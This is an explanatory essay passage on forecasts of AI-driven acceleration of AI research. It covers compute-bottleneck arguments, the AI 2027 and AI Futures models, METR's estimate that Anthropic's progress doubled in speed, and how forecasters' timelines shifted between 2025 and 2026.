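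*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for how much AI could increase research output by automating only some of the tasks. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and humans do the rest, unlimited AI labour multiplies output by at most 1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)). Here σ is below 1 and measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a lack of it on another. If σ is 0, the formula is Amdahl's law, and automating two-thirds of the tasks multiplies output by at most three. If σ is 0.5, the limit is nine.

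Newman largely conceded the point about human bottlenecks in the comments. By *AI 2027*'s definitions, the AI behind the 25-fold speed-up is already at least as good as the best humans at essentially every part of research, so no slow human tasks remain. Newman agreed with a commenter that their real disagreement was about how long such an AI would take to build, but still found the largest multipliers hard to believe. The same commenter thought compute was the more serious bottleneck, but guessed that much better research taste and flawless execution could make the same chips over 100 times as useful. The commenter extrapolated this from another guess, that the best employee at an AI company uses compute about ten times as well as the median one.

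Epoch had made the compute objection with a formula that economists use for production. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note by Davidson that also appeared on the forums, sets it out as follows, with equal weights on the two inputs:

*Y* = [½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is compute and *L* is research labour, all set to 1 today. When ρ is negative, the two inputs are complements, and without more compute even infinite labour can't raise *Y* above 2^(1/|ρ|). Epoch cited an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which gives a ceiling of about six times today's pace. Economic estimates in general run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and about 100 times today's pace.

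Davidson doubted that these estimates carry over to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson's most important argument was that research needs experiments rather than compute as such, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs.

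A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and that better algorithms don't let researchers run more of those. Davidson pointed out that the world could run fewer of these experiments than a decade earlier, because the largest training runs had grown faster than the supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress had not slowed down. This is good evidence that the largest experiments weren't the main constraint on progress in the past, when researchers still had plenty to learn from smaller ones.

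Davidson himself guessed that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts the ceiling at 32 or higher. In that range, compute makes little difference until AI supplies about 100,000 times as much research labour as humans do. Even so, Davidson gave only a 10–40% chance that software alone would raise effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) 100,000-fold in under a year.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum objected to how both sides were using the formula, because it measures the ceiling from whatever mix of staff and chips exists today. A company with the same chips but only one researcher, who thinks ten times as slowly as a normal employee, would get the same ceiling relative to its own pace. The commenter's point was that this is absurd, since hiring a normal staff would help that company enormously. Calculating a real ceiling requires knowing how scarce labour is relative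 to compute at the start.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to see how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute got cheaper relative to wages. The size of that change gives the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff, which is above 1 if companies can readily replace one with the other and below 1 if they need both. In their growth model, an elasticity above 1 leads to an explosion if *r* is above 1. With an elasticity below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which they considered fairly implausible.

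Whitfill and Wu got an elasticity of 2.58 when they counted raw compute. When they instead counted the experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, they got −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. The second result is especially fragile. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of frontier-scale experiments in advance, and they warned that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The study shows that the answer depends heavily on what counts as an experiment, but it doesn't establish which definition is right.

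*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists possible shortages besides chips for experiments, namely data and the compute needed to train models and to run the AI researchers.

### From AI 2027's takeoff to the AI Futures Model

AI R&D uplift is the factor by which using AI speeds up AI software research. In *AI 2027*'s takeoff model, each doubling of uplift took about 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first doubling took a month, the whole series would take little more than three months. The AI Futures Project said that the model used an *r* of 2.77 at some points and 1.56 at others, and that the forecasters had derived these values from their own guess about how long humans would take to get from a superhuman coder to the next milestone. The values therefore added no independent evidence that progress would accelerate.

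The replacement model of December 2025 focuses on research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Once AI does all the coding, making it even faster adds little, because the company runs short of compute for experiments. Better taste lets the company get more out of each experiment. The outcome then depends on whether AI's taste improves quickly enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

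In the median case, with taste as the only thing improving, each doubling of uplift takes 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), or about 1.2, times as long as the last. The fraction in the exponent corresponds to 1/*r*, so *r* is about 0.8. But the model's inputs are very uncertain. Doublings get faster in 38% of its runs, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*. Most of the change came from a lower estimate of how fast AI's taste improves. The forecasters based that estimate on how quickly AIs had passed through the human range on various other measures.

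Takeoff can still be fast in this model even if each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, because the company can also acquire more chips. Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance of going from an automated coder (an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff) to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance in under three years. Both figures are higher than the model's, partly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. Daniel Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines, and thought disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more at this stage than better estimates of the inputs.

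### A takeoff from a new kind of algorithm

All of these models assume that a long series of improvements to today's kind of AI leads to superintelligence. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how the brain's learning algorithms might inform AI safety, rejected that assumption in "Foom & Doom", a pair of forum posts from June 2025. He expected superintelligence to come from a different, more brain-like learning algorithm, not from large language models. The human brain is the main evidence that such an algorithm exists, because people invented science and technology without anyone to imitate, using much the same brains as their hunter-gatherer ancestors.

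On this view, takeoff is fast because little work remains once the new algorithm starts to look impressive. Byrnes guessed that turning it into superintelligence from there might take relatively few chips and no more than 30 person-years of work. A small team could do that in a year or two without help from AI. So this route doesn't depend on *r*, and compute bottlenecks matter much less. It requires an algorithm that nobody had found, though, and trends in language models can't show how close anyone is to finding it.

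### The speed-up at Anthropic in 2026

In 2025 the argument relied on historical data and guesses about fully automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides a measurement from inside a leading company, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

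METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

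This is strong evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research, but it is little help in estimating *r*. In the growth model, adding research labour multiplies the growth rate by the same factor whatever β is. With λ = 0.6, slightly more than tripling the labour doubles the pace of software progress, whether *r* is 0.8 or 1.2. The value of *r* affects how that pace changes as software improves and further gains get harder to find. Distinguishing an *r* of 0.8 from 1.2 would therefore require knowing how much research labour AI had added and how the pace changed afterwards. Because Anthropic's supply of chips was not fixed, the effect of additional chips would also have to be removed.

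METR also found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.) These findings are some evidence against the most pessimistic estimates of ρ, under which research could never go much more than twice as fast without more compute. They can't rule out a ceiling of 6x or 30x, because a company that has only doubled its pace would not have reached either.

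## Why forecasts moved later around GPT-5 and earlier again in 2026

By the time METR measured the speed-up at Anthropic, the *AI 2027* forecasters had moved their dates later for most of 2025 and earlier for most of 2026. The table shows Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's median forecasts for AGI as they changed during 2025. AGI here means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the AI Futures Project also calls TED-AI, for "top-expert-dominating".

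| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2027 | |
| February 2025 | 2028 | |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | | 2033 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so the release can't explain the moves in February and July. In February, Kokotajlo attributed his move to Lifland and Jurkovic's argument about the obstacles between good benchmark scores and a superhuman coder. He suspected that a slowdown in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses huge amounts of text, had made him receptive to the argument. In July, Lifland cited corrections to the timelines model and a trial in which AI tools had slowed programmers down.

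Both men had changed their forecasts by far more in the past. Kokotajlo's median was around 2050 in early 2020, and Lifland's was 2060 in 2021. In January 2026, several newspapers reported a dramatic retreat because they compared the 2027 date in *AI 2027*, which was a mode (the single most likely year), with the new medians. Kokotajlo's median had moved about two and a half years later since *AI 2027* came out, and Lifland's about three and a half.

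### The trial that found a slowdown

METR ran the trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects they had contributed to for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, typically a couple of hours long, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

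The developers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed AI had cut it by 20%.

The developers in METR's trial took 19% longer with AI, so they worked at 0.84 times their usual speed, while Lifland had estimated that AI was making software research 1.1 times as fast. The two figures measure different things. The developers knew their code extremely well, their projects had high standards, and fewer than half of them had used Cursor before. METR warned against applying the result to most developers or to later models. But the trial also cast doubt on developers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, which forecasters had relied on, because these developers were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

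METR ran a follow-up trial with newer tools in 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The slowdown had probably disappeared, but the trial could no longer measure the size of the benefit.

### GPT-5 and the jump that didn't happen

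METR put GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 4.5 hours, and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. The figures for o3 at the time were 1 hour 32 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%.

Shortly before GPT-5's release, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, forecast that its 50% horizon would be 2 hours 45 minutes, in a forum post that began *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025*. Horizons had recently been doubling every four months, and o3 had come out about four months earlier, so he doubled o3's horizon of an hour and a half and subtracted a little. A commenter noted that leaving out spurious failures would raise GPT-5's horizon to 2 hours 41 minutes, almost exactly what Greenblatt had forecast.

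Greenblatt moved his timelines later anyway, because GPT-5 had made a much faster path look unlikely. Early in 2025 he had seen a reasonable case for 8-hour horizons by August, because companies were using little of their computing power for reinforcement learning and could quickly use more, OpenAI might not yet have trained hard on long software tasks, and a larger pretraining run might finally go well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had already fallen short of that pace. If GPT-5 had reached a horizon above 6 hours, two doublings in four months, the faster path would have looked plausible again.

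Two weeks after GPT-5's release, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) lowered his estimate of the chance of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. His estimate for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%. Steady progress in 2025 had given him some reason to expect the METR trend to hold for longer, which partly offset the lack of a jump.

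His new forecast assumed that horizons would double about every 170 days. They had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, but he thought o3 might have been a one-time bump. Starting from GPT-5's scores:

- 80-hour tasks at 50% reliability are 5.1 doublings away, or 870 days, which gives the start of 2028.
- 167-hour tasks, a month of work, at 80% reliability are 8.6 doublings away, or four years, which gives August 2029.

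Greenblatt thought AI might start to speed up AI research substantially at the second point. He guessed that it would then take about two years to automate research engineering completely, and another 3 to 18 months to automate the rest of AI research. Together, these estimates put full automation between late 2031 and early 2033, in line with his 45%. For full automation by 2029, AI would probably need to reach the month-long tasks by the start of 2028, which he thought about 25% likely, and then get through the remaining stages unusually quickly.

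The 170-day assumption turned out to be too slow. It implies a 50% horizon of about 15 hours in November 2026. METR's figure at that point was about a working week, though METR had changed its task set by then.

Kokotajlo broadly agreed with the post but kept an earlier median, which Greenblatt traced to two disagreements. Kokotajlo gave a 35% chance that superexponential growth would make doublings twice as fast on average before AI reached those month-long tasks, and Greenblatt gave 10–15%. That speedup would move the date for reaching them from August 2029 to August 2027. Greenblatt also expected a longer wait between AI passing month-long benchmark tasks and replacing research engineers. He thought people use different skills for a week's work than for several months' work, so an AI could master week-long work without being close to mastering work that takes several months.

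Some commenters thought everyone was relying too heavily on one data set. Another doubted that computing power was the real limit on automating software engineering, because companies could turn huge numbers of old bug reports into training problems and use better models to help produce more. Someone replied that companies had already made the easy gains from this, and that doing more of it would only sustain the recent four-month doubling.

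One commenter argued that horizons would stop mattering once a team of AI agents could divide a long job into short ones. One objection was that an AI able to do each part might not know what the parts are. Another was that practice gets slower as tasks get longer, since a single attempt at an eight-month task might take an AI months. The commenter replied that dividing up a project is itself a fairly short task, and nobody explained why AI would find it especially hard.

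The commenter who emphasised training data was closer to right in that exchange. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post, estimates that 50% horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check are around 20 times those on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of about four. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, horizons were a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks.

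Outside the forums, some people drew a much stronger conclusion from GPT-5. The White House official Sriram Krishnan said that the idea of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong", and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *The New York Times* that the fever dream of imminent superintelligence was breaking. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in September that GPT-5 fit the existing trend. He argued that OpenAI had made it cheap and fast instead of very large, and could just as easily have called o3 GPT-5 four months earlier. He added that there had been many notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but only one between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so people had already got used to most of the improvement. He also pointed out that Marcus's own estimate was 8 to 15 years, which is not very far away.

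Even after updating his forecast, Greenblatt gave a 15% chance of full automation of AI research within three and a half years. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic should have moved its dates later. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted in March that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, but Mowshowitz put the actual share at about 40%.

### Five years from a change of model

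The largest delay of 2025 came from arithmetic. The AI Futures Project's replacement model, published in December, still extrapolated METR's trend to predict when AI would automate coding. With Lifland's inputs all set to their medians, the original time-horizon model had produced a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new one produced it in December 2031. The forecasters broke down the difference as follows:

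| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New parameter values, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute counted as an input to research | 1 year |

The two-year item corrects two errors in the original model, which took too little account of diminishing returns to research and gave too much credit to AIs partway to a superhuman coder. The second error came from the bug described earlier and an optimistic choice of curve. The forecasters said that these improvements to the model had changed their views more than any new evidence. Only 0.6 years of the five came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than they had predicted.

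A forecast that can move five years with so little data behind the change should have wide error bars. Lifland had allowed for something like this in April 2025 by putting his own median for a superhuman coder later than his model's. In December his forecast was again later than the model's, by about a year and a half for an automated coder. Kokotajlo still felt that full automation of coding was less than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model.

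Thomas Kwa objected to how much the new model depends on one of its 33 parameters, the one that sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Changing it could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Kwa wrote in February 2026, drops time horizons altogether and uses eight parameters. The share of AI research that AI can do, *f*, follows an S-shaped curve:

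*f* = σ(*v* · (log *E* − log *E*₅₀))

*E* is effective compute, *E*₅₀ is the level at which AI can do half the work, and *v* sets how quickly further increases in *E* automate the rest. If *f* is the share of the work AI does, then by Amdahl's law AI multiplies research labour by 1/(1 − *f*), which is 2 when AI does half the work and 100 when it does 99%.

Kwa guessed that 1/*v* lies between 1.5 and 4.2, which means that effective compute must grow by a factor of 1,000 to 240 million to go from 50% to 99%. Kwa also assumed that effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year, with a factor of 5 from software and 2.6 from hardware. At that rate, this wide range of growth would take only 2.7 to 7.5 years. The full simulation, which also includes diminishing returns and a later slowdown in hardware, has a median of 2032.

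Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it. Kwa's model agrees with the larger model without needing superexponential growth, which suggests that the forecast doesn't depend on that assumption. The agreement is weaker evidence that the inputs are right, because Kwa took many of them from other timelines models or from asking around.

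### The reversal in 2026

In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that benchmark trends would slow within a year or two, as reinforcement learning became harder to scale up. He would move his forecast earlier if the trends continued at the same pace or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026.

The trends continued at the same pace. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AGI medians in the first table, which are for a more demanding milestone, also moved about a year and a half earlier.

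Much of the change came from METR's revised task set and results for new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Individual scores were still noisy. METR first gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14.5 hours, nearly three times its predecessor's, then lowered it to 12 after finding a problem in the calculations.

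Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles steadily every four months, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier. In a comment on the forum version of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Greenblatt said his forecasts were close to Lifland's, but somewhat earlier for an automated coder and somewhat later for TED-AI.

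By then, the forecasters could also check *AI 2027* against events. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a forum post from autumn 2025, found that events were only about a month behind the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged their forecasts more harshly, concluding in February that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They raised the figure to about 75% in July.

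One critic pointed out that benchmark scores and data-centre construction raised this average, while AI's speed-up of research, which drives the story, was at only 17% of its predicted level. Kokotajlo and Lifland had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the story's starting point, which explains part of the shortfall. Revenue at the leading companies later overtook the prediction. By August the forecasters were giving a range of 70–90%. They also counted some clear misses, such as the Chinese government's consolidation of the country's AI projects, which the story had predicted for mid-2026.

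In August they added two alternatives to time horizons for dating the automated coder, namely company revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The uplift method extrapolates the extra speed, *u* − 1, at a constant doubling time *T*:

time remaining = *T* · log₂((*u*_AC − 1)/(*u*_now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, which puts the automated coder 21 months away, in May 2028. The current uplift is the weakest of these estimates. The top of METR's 2026 range, 1.2, would give 33 months, while the average of 4 that Anthropic's employees reported in a survey would give 13. Kokotajlo argued that the doubling time could still be estimated from employees' reports if they always exaggerate by about the same amount. That is a fair defence of the trend, but the forecast also depends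 on the starting level, which METR's first trial had shown programmers can badly misjudge.

Kokotajlo found it encouraging that all three methods gave him similar dates, although the forecasters conceded that they might have unconsciously picked inputs that confirmed their views. The August medians for an automated coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* specifies that these medians assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

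Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic made those forecasts out of date. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used it to calculate that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of so large a speedup by November had been less than 4%. All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher, meaning one that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers, in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028.

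Several simple extrapolations supported the same conclusion, with dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Among the runs of the forecasters' model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Runs that also matched a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May gave later dates, because they implied slower growth. The forecasters published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the conclusion.

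Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also thought many of them were just catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, had found a similar lag when comparing 18 months of forecasts with results. Superforecasters, people with strong records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

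In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026), who had largely endorsed METR's findings, thought forecasters were reading too much into them. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but Tadepalli thought extra compute for experiments was a likely one, which would make AI's own contribution smaller than 1.7. Tadepalli also objected to the step from a superhuman AI researcher to TED-AI. People with long timelines usually expect that step to be slow because AI would need data from fields outside AI research. METR's findings concern only AI research, so these people have no reason to change their minds.
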